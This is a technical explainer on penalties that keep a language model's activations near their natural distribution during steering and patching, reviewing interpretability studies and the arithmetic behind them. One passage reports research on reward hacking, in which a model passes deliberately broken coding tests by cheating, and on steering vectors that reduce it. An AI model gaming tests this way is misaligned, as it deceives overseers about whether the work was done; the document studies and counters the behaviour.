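# Penalties that keep language model activations close to their original distribution during interventions

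## Interventions on activations and the shifts they cause

Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation or hidden state, for every token position. It does this by adding its own output to the activations from the layer below. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at the last layer determines the probabilities of the next token.

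An intervention is a deliberate change to a language model's activations while the model runs. Engineers intervene to control a model, for instance to make it refuse harmful requests more often without retraining it. Interpretability researchers change part of an activation and observe the effect on the output to learn how the model's internal computation produces its behaviour. In both cases, an edit that produces the wanted output may put the model into a state that it never reaches on ordinary text. The model's other abilities may suffer in that state, and its computation may differ from the one under study. A distribution-shift penalty is a term in the intervention's training loss that grows as the edited activations move away from a reference distribution, often a sample of the unedited model's own activations.

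The simplest way to control a model through its activations is to add a steering vector, a fixed direction that makes a behaviour more or less likely. Engineers often compute this vector as a difference of means, subtracting the average activation on prompts that do not show the behaviour from the average on prompts that do. The edited activation is h + m·v, where h is the original activation, v the steering vector and m a number that sets the strength. The method takes little compute, but *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that its effect can vary substantially with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer.

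In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a source input and stores an activation, then runs it on a target input and overwrites some or all of the corresponding activation with the stored values, rather than adding to it as in steering. If the output moves towards the answer for the source input, the researcher infers that the overwritten part carried the relevant information. This inference assumes that the patched state is realistic for the model.

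### Mean, covariance and second moment

A small example can show what "realistic" can mean, using four activations with two coordinates each: (7, 2), (6, 3), (3, 0) and (4, −1). Their mean is (5, 1), and their deviations from it are (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). The covariance matrix averages the products of these deviations. Each coordinate has a variance of 2.5, and the covariance between the two is 2, which is positive because the coordinates rise and fall together.

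The second-moment matrix averages the products of the coordinates without subtracting the mean. Its diagonal entries are 27.5 and 3.5, and its off-diagonal entries are 7. Of the 27.5, 25 is the square of the first coordinate's mean, 5, and the other 2.5 is its variance. In general, the second moment equals the covariance plus the mean times its transpose, so the two matrices can differ greatly when the mean activation is far from zero.

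The covariance also shows that two points equally far from the mean can differ in how unusual they are. The points (7, 3) and (7, −1) both lie 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance, but the four activations vary more along the diagonal on which both coordinates rise (variance 4.5) than across it (variance 0.5). Mahalanobis distance is measured in standard deviations along each of these directions. By this measure, (7, 3) lies 1.33 from the mean, closer than the four original points at 1.41, and (7, −1) lies 4 away.

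Steering by adding the same vector to every activation shifts the mean but leaves the covariance unchanged. Patching a single coordinate can leave the mean unchanged but remove the covariance between coordinates. For example, copying the first coordinate of (7, 2) into (4, −1) gives (7, −1). Each value is ordinary, but the combination is far outside the natural spread. Across all sixteen pairings of sources and targets, the mean stays at (5, 1) and each variance stays at 2.5, but the covariance between the coordinates drops from 2 to 0.

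### Why edited activations leave the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this observation in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose that the natural activations of one class fill a disc of radius r centred at (0, 0), with one activation at the right-hand edge, (r, 0), and another at the top edge, (0, r). A patch that combines the first coordinate of the former with the second coordinate of the latter produces an activation at (r, r). This point is √2 times r from the centre, about 41 per cent farther than the edge is.

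Like the disc, every convex shape except a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes fails to contain some patches of its own members. If a set contains all such patches, it must also contain every combination of coordinate values that each occur somewhere in it, because we can start from any member and overwrite its coordinates one at a time with values from other members without leaving the set. A disc, an ellipse or a tilted box lacks some of these combinations, so enough patching will eventually produce a point outside the set. The theorem does not establish how often this happens in a real model or how far outside the set the patched states end up.

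When natural activations lie on a curved set, steering them in a straight line soon moves them off it. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), one group of activations makes the model predict numbers from a normal distribution with mean 300, and another does so for mean 700. Steering from the first group towards the second along the difference of their centres should produce a similar distribution with mean 500 on the way. The predictions do reach a mean of 500, but their variance is large and they no longer have the intended shape. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) likewise finds that straight-line steering takes the outputs far from those the model gives without intervention, while steering along the curve of natural activations keeps them close.

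Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that an activation steered by a difference of means almost surely does not exactly match any activation that a prompt can produce. The set of possible prompts is countable, so their activations leave gaps everywhere in a continuous space, and a shift of almost any size lands in a gap. The result applies to negligible shifts as well as ruinous ones, so it does not show how far a steered activation lies from natural ones or whether the difference matters.

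Grant and colleagues measured how far three intervention methods move activations from their original distribution. In mean-difference patching, they added the difference between the mean activations of two conditions, following an experiment by Feng and Steinhardt (2024) on how models bind entities to their attributes. They used 100 contexts and four token positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and averaged the result over all layers.

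Their second case is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. They compared 2,000 rebuilt activations with natural ones at layer 25 of the same model.

The comparison used 1,000 activations for the remaining method, Boundless DAS. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) learns an invertible linear map that expresses activations in new coordinates. It then swaps a block of those coordinates between two runs and maps the result back. The map is trained so that the model gives the answer the swap should cause. Boundless DAS also learns the size of the block.

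Grant and colleagues measured the shift with the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to turn it into another set. They computed an approximation over all coordinates. As a baseline, they compared natural activations with other natural activations, the ones that each intervention was supposed to imitate. For all three methods, the distance between intervened and natural activations exceeded this baseline.

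The autoencoder's reconstruction shifts the activations even though it aims to leave them unchanged. The three results are hard to rank because the figure for mean-difference patching averages over every layer, while the autoencoder figure comes from one. A larger distance also does not make a method invalid. Grant and colleagues state that the measurement shows only that a shift is present.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

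The effect of a shift depends on the computation that follows. Suppose the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). Adding (1, 1) to the activation doesn't change the result, because the dot product of (1, 1) with each row is zero. Vectors that the matrix maps to zero make up its null space. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to all the computation after a given layer. They call a shift behaviourally null if adding it to each of the natural states under consideration leaves the final output the same.

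A shift can also be harmless when a block of coordinates influences later layers only through the coordinates' signs. An intervention may push such a coordinate well past its natural values without changing the outcome, as long as the sign is right. A penalty that treated all departures equally would needlessly discourage these shifts.

Whether a shift is harmful also depends on what the experimenter wants to conclude. In the matrix example, the shift leaves the total unchanged but changes individual products within it, since 1 times 1 differs from 1 times 0. It therefore doesn't harm a claim about the whole multiplication, but it could harm a claim about one of the terms. In slides for a talk on the work, Grant and colleagues distinguish between claiming to have found *a* pathway that does some job and claiming to have found *the* pathway. An off-distribution state can support the first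 claim and still undermine the second.

They also offer a practical test for whether a shift is harmless. The test projects an intervened activation onto the flat surface that best fits its nearest natural neighbours in the intended class. The shift is the part of the activation left over after this projection. The test then adds the shift to a broad set of natural activations, and if no output changes by more than a set tolerance, it classes the shift as harmless. The result is approximate because it holds only for the states and contexts in the evaluation set.

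Interventions that break correlations between activations can produce misleading support for the experimenter's hypothesis. In one constructed example, a layer outputs h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and the sign of the output decides the answer. The first two coordinates are always equal in natural states, so they cancel and only the last two affect the answer. The target state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only the second coordinate from source to target produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which gives −1, the same as the source. A researcher could easily conclude that the second coordinate determines the answer, even though it has no net influence in natural states. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models, so the example shows that this error is possible but not that it is common.

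### A flipped answer through a silent unit

Their main example uses a nonlinear network and needs no such cancellation. It feeds a four-coordinate activation into three units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero:

- Unit 1 computes 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5.
- Unit 2 computes h₂ − 0.5.
- Unit 3 computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄.

The network adds the three results and answers "class A" if the total is above zero. Each class has two natural activations. The mean of class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and that of class B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the mean-difference vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows how the network processes each state.

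| State | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
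| Mean of class A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edit produces the intended output in both cases. In case 1, however, it works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural activation of either class. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. A researcher who used the flipped answer to explain how the network recognises class A would be describing a mechanism that the network never uses. In case 2, the edit works through unit 1, which the network does use for one of the natural class-A states.

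As a check, Grant and colleagues project the edited state onto the region between the natural class-A states, and the flip disappears. They take this as confirmation that the off-distribution part of the edit caused the flip. The arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion, because projection also cancels the flip in case 2, where no silent unit was involved. For both edited states, the nearest point in that region is the class-A mean, which has a total of zero in the last row of the table. This zero also matters for any method that pulls edits towards a mean, because it shows that in a nonlinear network the average of two class-A states need not itself count as class A.

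A hidden pathway can also be dormant, leaving the answer unchanged in the context that the researcher tests but changing it in another. To show this, Grant and colleagues add a final layer with three possible answers and a context value that comes from elsewhere in the input. With the edited state from case 1, answer A scores 0.25 and ties with B, which always scores 0.25. The network breaks ties in favour of the earlier letter. The score for C is the output of unit 3, plus the context value, minus 1.

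When the context value is zero, C scores −0.5 and the edit appears to succeed. When the context value is 0.9, C scores 0.4 and the answer changes to C. A natural class-A state in the same context keeps the answer A, with C scoring −0.1, because unit 3 contributes nothing. The edit therefore moves the network closer to a wrong answer, but the answer changes only on some inputs.

No finite set of tests can rule out every dormant change, so Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report any shift outside the null space and repeat their interventions in varied contexts. They also train interventions with a loss that pulls edited states towards natural ones, but they warn that a smaller shift reduces the risk of hidden pathways without removing it. All of these networks are hand-built, so they prove that the failures can occur, but how often they occur in a large language model is still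 unknown.

### Why strong steering degrades the output

When interventions are used to control a model, a well-known sign of a shift is incoherent text. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates this damage from the intended effect of steering by distinguishing preference, the model's tendency towards the target concept, from utility, its ability to produce a coherent answer to the task regardless of the concept. If the task is to write a short restaurant review, a readable review has high utility whether it praises or condemns the food, but a string of disconnected words has low utility even if many of them are compliments.

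To measure preference and utility, they paired each prompt with two answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, and utility is the log-odds of their sum. They ran the experiment on two open chat models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with tasks on psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench. They tested steering vectors and two methods that change the model's weights.

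The curves had much the same shape for all three kinds of intervention. As the strength m increased from zero, preference rose almost linearly, then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell as m moved away from zero in either direction.

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with an activation manifold, a low-dimensional region in which the activations of well-handled inputs concentrate. They assume that the later layers can decode an activation reliably when it lies near this region and less reliably the further away it is. Steering moves the activation along a straight line, which may cross the region at some strength m₀ and then leaves it behind. They model the remaining validity as

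D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p),

with separate values of m₀, L and p for positive and negative strengths. D is 1 where the line meets the region. L sets how far the activation can travel before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. With p = 1, for example, validity falls to one half at a distance of √L.

Utility then depends only on D, apart from a scale and an offset. Preference is the product of D and a term proportional to m. At low strengths, D stays close to 1 and preference rises linearly. At high strengths, the decay in D overtakes the growth in the other term, so increasing the strength further adds little preference and still reduces utility.

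The fitted curves match the data closely. R², the share of variation that a curve accounts for, exceeds 0.95 in most settings for preference, with a low of 0.83, and is at least 0.96 for utility. This supports the shape of the curves, but Xu and colleagues assume the manifold and do not measure any activation's distance from it, and a formula with six adjustable shape parameters can fit many smooth declines. Their measure of utility counts only the probability of the two prepared answers, so it falls if steering moves probability to a third answer that is equally coherent. The account remains a plausible reason for keeping edits near natural activations, though it would be stronger if the distances were measured directly.

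### Interventions close to natural variation

Some interventions keep activations close to their original distribution. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B, arrive at a stated confidence such as "Almost certain". They examined whether the model computes its confidence only when prompted for it, or computes it earlier and stores it. Their evidence suggests that the model stores it at the newline token directly after the answer.

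Researchers built a steering vector by subtracting the mean activation of the 25 lowest-confidence trials from that of the 25 highest-confidence trials. They scaled the vector to 3 per cent of the activation's length, then multiplied it by 2 or 5. Adding it at the newline token raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. In other experiments, they restored the original activation at the newline after corrupting the answer, or replaced the activation with an average over many trials.

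Kumaran and colleagues then checked whether these edits had pushed the model's activations off their usual distribution. For each type of edit, they compared the altered and unaltered activations at layer 25, using cosine similarity (1 for two vectors that point the same way) and the ratio of their lengths. Cosines were above 0.99 throughout, and length ratios ranged from 0.91 to 1.10. For reference, they also compared natural activations with each other at the same position across 3,000 trials. The middle 90 per cent of those values ranged from about 0.997 to 1.000 for the cosine and from 0.90 to 1.11 for the length ratio.

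Kumaran and colleagues describe the edits as well within natural variation. This holds for the length ratios and for the cosines of patching, averaging and the weaker steering, but steering at strength 5 gives cosines of 0.992 to 0.995, which fall below the natural range. The cosine is also an insensitive measure here. Natural activations from different questions have cosines of nearly 1 with each other, which suggests that they share one large common component, much as a large mean dominates a second-moment matrix. With such a component, an edit can be unusual in a direction with little natural spread and still hardly change the angle. Neither the cosine nor the length ratio takes the covariance into account.

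Comparing the newline with the next token provides stronger support. Edits at the next token caused shifts of similar size but had almost no effect on confidence. Restoring the original activation recovered 24.3 per cent of the lost confidence at the newline, compared with −1.4 per cent at the next token. If general disruption caused the results, they should have appeared at both positions. The comparison is weaker evidence against a hidden pathway that happens to start at the newline.

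An experiment by Kumaran and colleagues comes close to excluding that as well. They copied the whole activation at the newline from one question's run into another's, so the model had produced the inserted vector itself and only the surrounding context was different. Low-confidence activations lowered the stated confidence of high-confidence answers, and high-confidence activations raised that of low-confidence answers. Both changes were larger than those caused by swaps between questions of equal confidence.

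## What training on desired examples alone leaves open

When Kumaran and colleagues copied a whole activation from one run into another, they had no choice to make about which part to change or by how much. Most interventions have adjustable parameters, such as the entries of a steering vector, and engineers often set them by training. The simplest objective is the average negative log-probability of the desired outputs:

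L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Here θ denotes the parameters of the intervention, xᵢ is one of N prompts, yᵢ is its desired output, and p_θ is the probability the model assigns with the intervention in place. The model's own weights stay fixed.

*ChainSearch* (2026), for example, trains a steering vector to make a model's final answers correct. The researchers let the model write out its reasoning, then adjust the vector to raise the average log-probability of a correct answer's tokens after that reasoning. They keep the vector with the lowest loss on validation answers, and only later check whether the model answers correctly when it writes new responses under steering. The training loss would not increase if the vector garbled every other kind of text.

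A penalised objective adds a second term:

J(θ) = L(θ) + λ R(θ).

R is the distribution-shift penalty and λ sets its weight. L depends only on the probabilities of the desired tokens in the desired examples. R compares intervened activations with a reference distribution and needs no desired answers, so engineers can compute it on the desired prompts, on ordinary text or on inputs that the model should keep handling the same way. When λ = 0, the objective is target-only.

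### An edit with a free coordinate

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and the desired answer has probability σ(h₁), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). On the desired examples h₁ is 0, so the probability is 0.5. Adding the vector (1, c) raises it to 0.73 and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.31, whatever the value of c. Suppose also that the model answers "yes" on an unrelated task when h₂ is positive. For an input with h₂ = 2, the edit (1, −3) changes the answer from "yes" to "no" while (1, 0) preserves it, even though both edits have the same loss on the desired examples.

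More training doesn't help, because the loss has zero gradient with respect to c. The vector's c keeps its initial value, whether that is zero or random. More desired examples don't help either if the desired answer depends only on h₁.

If we let the size of the edit vary by replacing the 1 with an adjustable number a, the loss keeps falling as a grows, so no finite edit is best. Adding the penalty 0.1(a² + c²) gives a single minimum, at about a = 1.18 and c = 0. Other penalties give other values of c, depending on how they measure a shift.

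*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar freedom in two language models, with steering vectors for five traits at middle layers. Researchers perturbed the vectors in perpendicular directions, extracted them by other methods and varied the prompts, but could not distinguish geometrically different vectors by their effect on behaviour. All the vectors steered the models reliably, so in these tests the free component did little visible harm to control, unlike the −3 in the example above. It is a bigger problem for interpretability, because a vector's success does not show that its direction represents the trait. The experiments did not test whether an added constraint, such as sparsity, would single out one vector.

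### An effect larger than the whole activation's

The unlimited growth of *a* has a counterpart in interpretability experiments. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies activation patching from a source input into a target input, called the base. The output measure is the log-odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. Replacing the entire input changes these log-odds by T, the total effect.

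Their reference is whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation at the chosen site. It involves no training, so its effect, G, can only come from what the network computes at that site. At the readout (the last layer's activation at the last position), G equals T because the rest of the computation depends only on that activation. At a single position in an earlier layer, G is usually smaller because the other positions still have their activations from the base input.

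DAS, by contrast, learns a direction and copies only the component along it. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the median DAS score is two to three times that of whole-state patching, although DAS copies only one component of the state. Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. The base review calls the film sweet, the source review calls it vile, and the model must complete a verdict with "great" or "terrible". Averaged over 100 test pairs, copying one learned direction at the readout moves the answer 3.0 times as far as copying all 896 coordinates.

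The explanation starts from a first-order approximation, which treats the later computation as linear over the range of the patch. Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of the log-odds, which gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. Copying the component along a unit direction d moves the activation by (d·Δ)d, so its effect is

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ).

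These products add up to w·Δ, the effect of the whole activation, when summed over a full set of perpendicular directions. One part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

Take Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does patching only along (1, 0), the direction in which the input changes the activation. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w, about (0.92, 0.38), has an effect of 1.207. Patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207, so the two effects sum to 1. The halfway patch moves the activation by (0.85, 0.35), but the change of input doesn't affect the second coordinate, so the larger effect isn't evidence of a cleaner concept.

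For many pairs at once, Tanyel and Ayvaz average the products of w and Δ into a symmetric matrix M. The mean effect of a direction is then dᵀMd, which can take any value between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M, and the effect of whole-state patching is the sum of all the eigenvalues. When the gradients of all pairs point along one shared direction, at an angle θ to the mean change of the activation, the largest possible effect is

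½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole. At 45 degrees this gives the 1.207 of the example. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle at the readout was 79.7 degrees, which gives about 3.3. The angle can be computed before any training, and it predicted the largest effect that a search could find to within a median of 2.1 to 5.6 per cent per model.

### Changing only the objective

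The network fixes the range of possible effects, and the training objective determines where in that range a learned direction ends up. Tanyel and Ayvaz divide objectives into three kinds:

- Effect-seeking objectives keep rewarding a larger effect. Cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the source's answer, does so until that probability is close to 1.
- Target-aimed objectives reach their minimum at a chosen effect. An example is the squared difference between each pair's effect and its own T.
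- Representation-only objectives ignore the effect of the intervention. They include differences of means and linear probes, which use only the activations and their labels.

The experiment covered 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, which gave 1,168 usable combinations. For each combination, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS under different objectives, using the same three random starting points for each objective. The table gives the effects at the readout after one pass through the training data.

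| Training objective | What minimises it | Effect at the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | certainty about the source's answer | 1.64 to 3.00 T (range of model medians) |
| Squared error | an effect of T on each pair | median distance of 3.0 per cent from T |
| CDAS | the next-token distribution of the source run | 0.91 to 1.06 T (range of model medians) |

With cross-entropy, the effect was significantly above T in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations. Training for ten passes gave much the same result, so unfinished training does not explain the excess. Only the objective differed between the runs, which is strong evidence that the objective causes most of the excess.

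The exceptions fit the same account. In 27 of the 28 combinations where some direction exceeded T but cross-entropy did not, the base input's answer was "ever", to which the models already assigned a very low probability. Lowering the log-odds of "ever" further would have increased the measured effect, but cross-entropy barely falls when an improbable word becomes less probable.

The excess persists on new examples of the same task. On prompts held out from training in RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities, cross-entropy DAS exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could exceed it. Held-out tests rule out effects specific to the training examples, but the excess is common to all examples. It can also be undetectable from accuracy. In 317 of the 1,103 combinations with an excess, DAS and whole-state patching both produced the source's answer on every test pair.

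### Effects at sites that the network barely uses

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 sites away from the readout in six small models. Each site is one region of the sentence at one layer. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of these sites. In the film review, copying the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 T, while using only the learned direction moved it by 0.86 T.

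At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the site together with one other region of the same layer. Most of the DAS effects at these sites were small, with a median of 0.04 T. Still, a researcher using DAS to map where a model processes a concept could mark thousands of sites that the network does not measurably use for it.

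Much of the excess depends on attention, which lets one position draw information from others. A learned direction can make the last position attend more strongly to the edited site, even when copying the whole activation would not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the base run, the excess at the verb almost disappeared. Across all sites, this removed 58 per cent of the summed excess and kept 90 per cent of the summed effect of whole-state patching. Even an edit no larger than the natural change can therefore alter how the model moves information between positions.

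The choice of target also matters more inside the network. A squared error aimed at T overshot whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 T, close to the 0.11 T for cross-entropy. This is unsurprising because most sites contribute only a fraction of T, while the loss pushed the effect at every site toward the full T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz aimed the same loss at each site's own G, the learned effects closely followed G.

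These measurements do not carry over directly to steering, because the models had no instruction tuning and the interventions copied components between runs rather than adding a fixed steering vector. Whole-state patching inside the network also puts an activation from one sentence into the context of another, and the combination can itself be unnatural. In one small model, patching two words of a review moved the answer by about 1.2 T.

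### Aiming at a target without constraining the activation

A target-aimed loss removes excess effect, but it does not penalize changes in activation statistics. In the example with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), suppose the target effect is 1. The direction (1, 0) reaches it by moving the activation by (1, 0), exactly as the source input does. The direction (0.71, 0.71) also reaches it, but moves the activation by (0.5, 0.5). Both have zero loss, although the second moves the activation by 0.5 in a coordinate that the inputs never change, which is more than the 0.35 of the effect-seeking solution.

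CDAS, by Bao and colleagues (2026), is a variant of DAS. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, it keeps the intervention of DAS but compares the patched model's next-token probabilities with those of the source run over the whole vocabulary. Bao and colleagues argue that maximising the probability of a label makes steering prone to overfitting, and that matching a distribution is a weaker but more faithful form of supervision.

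The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint and is zero only when they are identical. Suppose the source run gives its answer a probability of 0.6 and a single alternative 0.4. A patch that raises the answer's probability to 0.99 lowers the cross-entropy loss from 0.51 to 0.01, so training on cross-entropy favors it. The same change raises the divergence from zero to about 0.14, so minimizing the divergence instead favors a patch that matches the source run's level of confidence.

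At the readout, this mostly works. If every pair changes the activation along a single line, copying the component along that line reproduces the source run exactly, and the divergence reaches zero. Other variation between pairs can move training away from this solution, and individual results ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 T, although medians were close to T. Inside the network, CDAS is still trained to match the source run's final output, regardless of how much the chosen site contributes to it. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that it changed the output at 3,720 sites where whole-state patching showed no significant positive effect; cross-entropy did so at 4,300. Because its target comes from the source runs, CDAS also does not protect unrelated prompts, unlike a KL penalty that compares the edited and unedited models on those prompts.

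Engineers can limit a steering vector's effect by stopping its training at a target loss. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's test without doing what the task intends. The experiments use Qwen3.5-27B on coding problems with deliberately broken tests, which the model can pass only by cheating. The training data contain 108 passages in which the model commits to a hack, each paired with six short completions in which it declines.

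They build on a method by Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), which trains a vector to make desired completions more likely and undesired ones less likely. In their version, a completion with loss ℓ contributes

max(0, ℓ − ε)²

to the objective, where ε is the target loss. (Meek and colleagues write the target as λ, but it is not a penalty weight.) The contribution shrinks as ℓ approaches ε and is zero below it, so training stops pushing on that completion unless its loss rises again.

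It is important to apply the target to each completion rather than to their average loss. With a target of 1, two completions with losses of 0.1 and 1.9 meet it on average, although training has pushed the first far past the target and left the second well short. Applying the target separately stops training on the first and continues it on the second. Meek and colleagues introduced this rule to prevent training from making some examples incoherent. They report that their interventions reduce reward hacking without harming coherence or capability to a comparable degree. Those interventions also include vectors made without this training and a cap that edits an activation only when it passes a threshold, so the overall result does not show how much the stopping rule contributes.

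In the two-coordinate example, a target loss of 0.31 stops a from growing past 1, but every edit (1, c) still satisfies the objective. If training starts from a small vector, stopping early may also leave less time for c to drift, but the target loss doesn't measure or correct that drift.

### Whether the excess reveals a dormant pathway

Before Tanyel and Ayvaz traced the excess to the objective, researchers had disagreed about what they could infer about the network from such an effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that a learned direction can create a variable instead of finding one. They illustrate this with a network that turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, so its output is x. The first coordinate varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second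 could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant.

Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This output comes from using the variation in the disconnected first coordinate to switch on the dormant second one. The patch therefore appears to have found where the network stores its input, even though the third coordinate, which normally carries the signal, still has its old value.

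Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They trained DAS on the hidden activations of an MLP layer, which processes each position separately, to find a direction that encodes the order of the names. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the task.

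Patching the whole MLP activation strengthened the model's preference for the correct name by 8 per cent, while patching the learned direction weakened it by 46.7 per cent. The layer's output matrix maps at least three quarters of the activation's dimensions to zero, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in this null space. They reasoned that this should make little difference if the direction really carried the information, but the effect fell to 13.5 per cent.

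Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that natural activations generally vary partly within the null space of the next step, so a faithful direction can have a component there too. Their example is the third coordinate of the small network, which both sides agree truly carries the signal. Removing the null-space part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects a correct explanation.

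The arithmetic holds only if the remaining vector keeps its reduced length. If it is rescaled to unit length, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, it gives the full output of 5, but the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes the test too. Without rescaling, the misleading direction retains 40 per cent of its effect and the correct one only 20 per cent. This network's output depends on its activation only along a single line, so removing the null space reduces every direction to that line and the test cannot separate good directions from bad. The GPT-2 layer has a 768-dimensional output, so the test's failure in the small network doesn't settle what happened there.

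The two sides disagree about how much an effect of 46.7 per cent on GPT-2 means. Wu and colleagues regard the result as a failure to find any relevant structure, because the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that models often spread a signal over several components, so one component that shifts the log-odds halfway is significant even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

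Wu and colleagues also criticise another experiment, on factual recall, for training a direction on a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. Such a direction may encode nothing more general than "give this answer". The objection is fair for that experiment, but in Tanyel and Ayvaz's measurements the excess persists on held-out prompts, so more training pairs are not a complete remedy. For well-supported cases, Wu and colleagues would treat the effect as evidence of latent causal structure. The measurements are compatible with that reading if it means only that the network can respond in this way, which does not imply that it does so on ordinary inputs.

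Whole-state patching can measure how much of an effect the network produces itself, but it cannot determine whether a direction is genuine. In the small network, patching along the misleading direction gives 5, the same effect as copying the whole activation, so comparing the two does not expose the problem. Conversely, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2's residual stream that they accept as faithful after further tests, even though its effect of 140.7 per cent exceeds the full activation's 123.6 per cent. In the small network, the activations distinguish misleading from genuine directions more clearly. On every natural input, the first and third coordinates are equal and the second is zero. The patched activation (3, 2, 1) breaks both patterns, although its output is perfect.

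## Penalties on changes in mean and covariance

The covariance matrix reflects both patterns that the patched activation (3, 2, 1) broke. If the source and base inputs are independent with variance 1, patching along the misleading direction leaves the mean activation unchanged but raises the variance of the second coordinate from 0 to 0.5 and changes its covariance with the third from 0 to −0.5. A training loss can penalise such changes by comparing the mean and covariance of intervened activations with those of the unedited model's activations.

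### The penalty and its gradient

Computing the penalty takes four steps:

1. Run the unedited model on a sample of text and store its activations at the chosen layer.
2. Compute their mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, which stay fixed during training.
3. Run the model with the intervention in place on a batch that gives n activations h′, and compute their mean μ′ and covariance Σ′.
4. Add up the squared gaps:

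R = ‖μ′ − μ₀‖² + ‖Σ′ − Σ₀‖²_F.

The subscript F stands for the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the earlier example of patching one coordinate, only the covariance between the coordinates changed, from 2 to 0. The mean term is therefore 0, and the covariance term is 2² + 2² = 8 because the off-diagonal entry appears twice.

To train the intervention, we need the gradient of R with respect to each activation. Moving one activation h′ by a small amount δ changes Σ′ by

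(1/n)(δ(h′ − μ′)ᵀ + (h′ − μ′)δᵀ).

The move also shifts the mean, but this has no first-order effect on Σ′ because the deviations from the mean sum to zero. Squaring the gap gives a factor of 2 and the two halves of the expression contribute equally, so the gradient of the covariance term is

(4/n)(Σ′ − Σ₀)(h′ − μ′).

The mean term adds (2/n)(μ′ − μ₀). Backpropagation then carries both to the parameters of the intervention.

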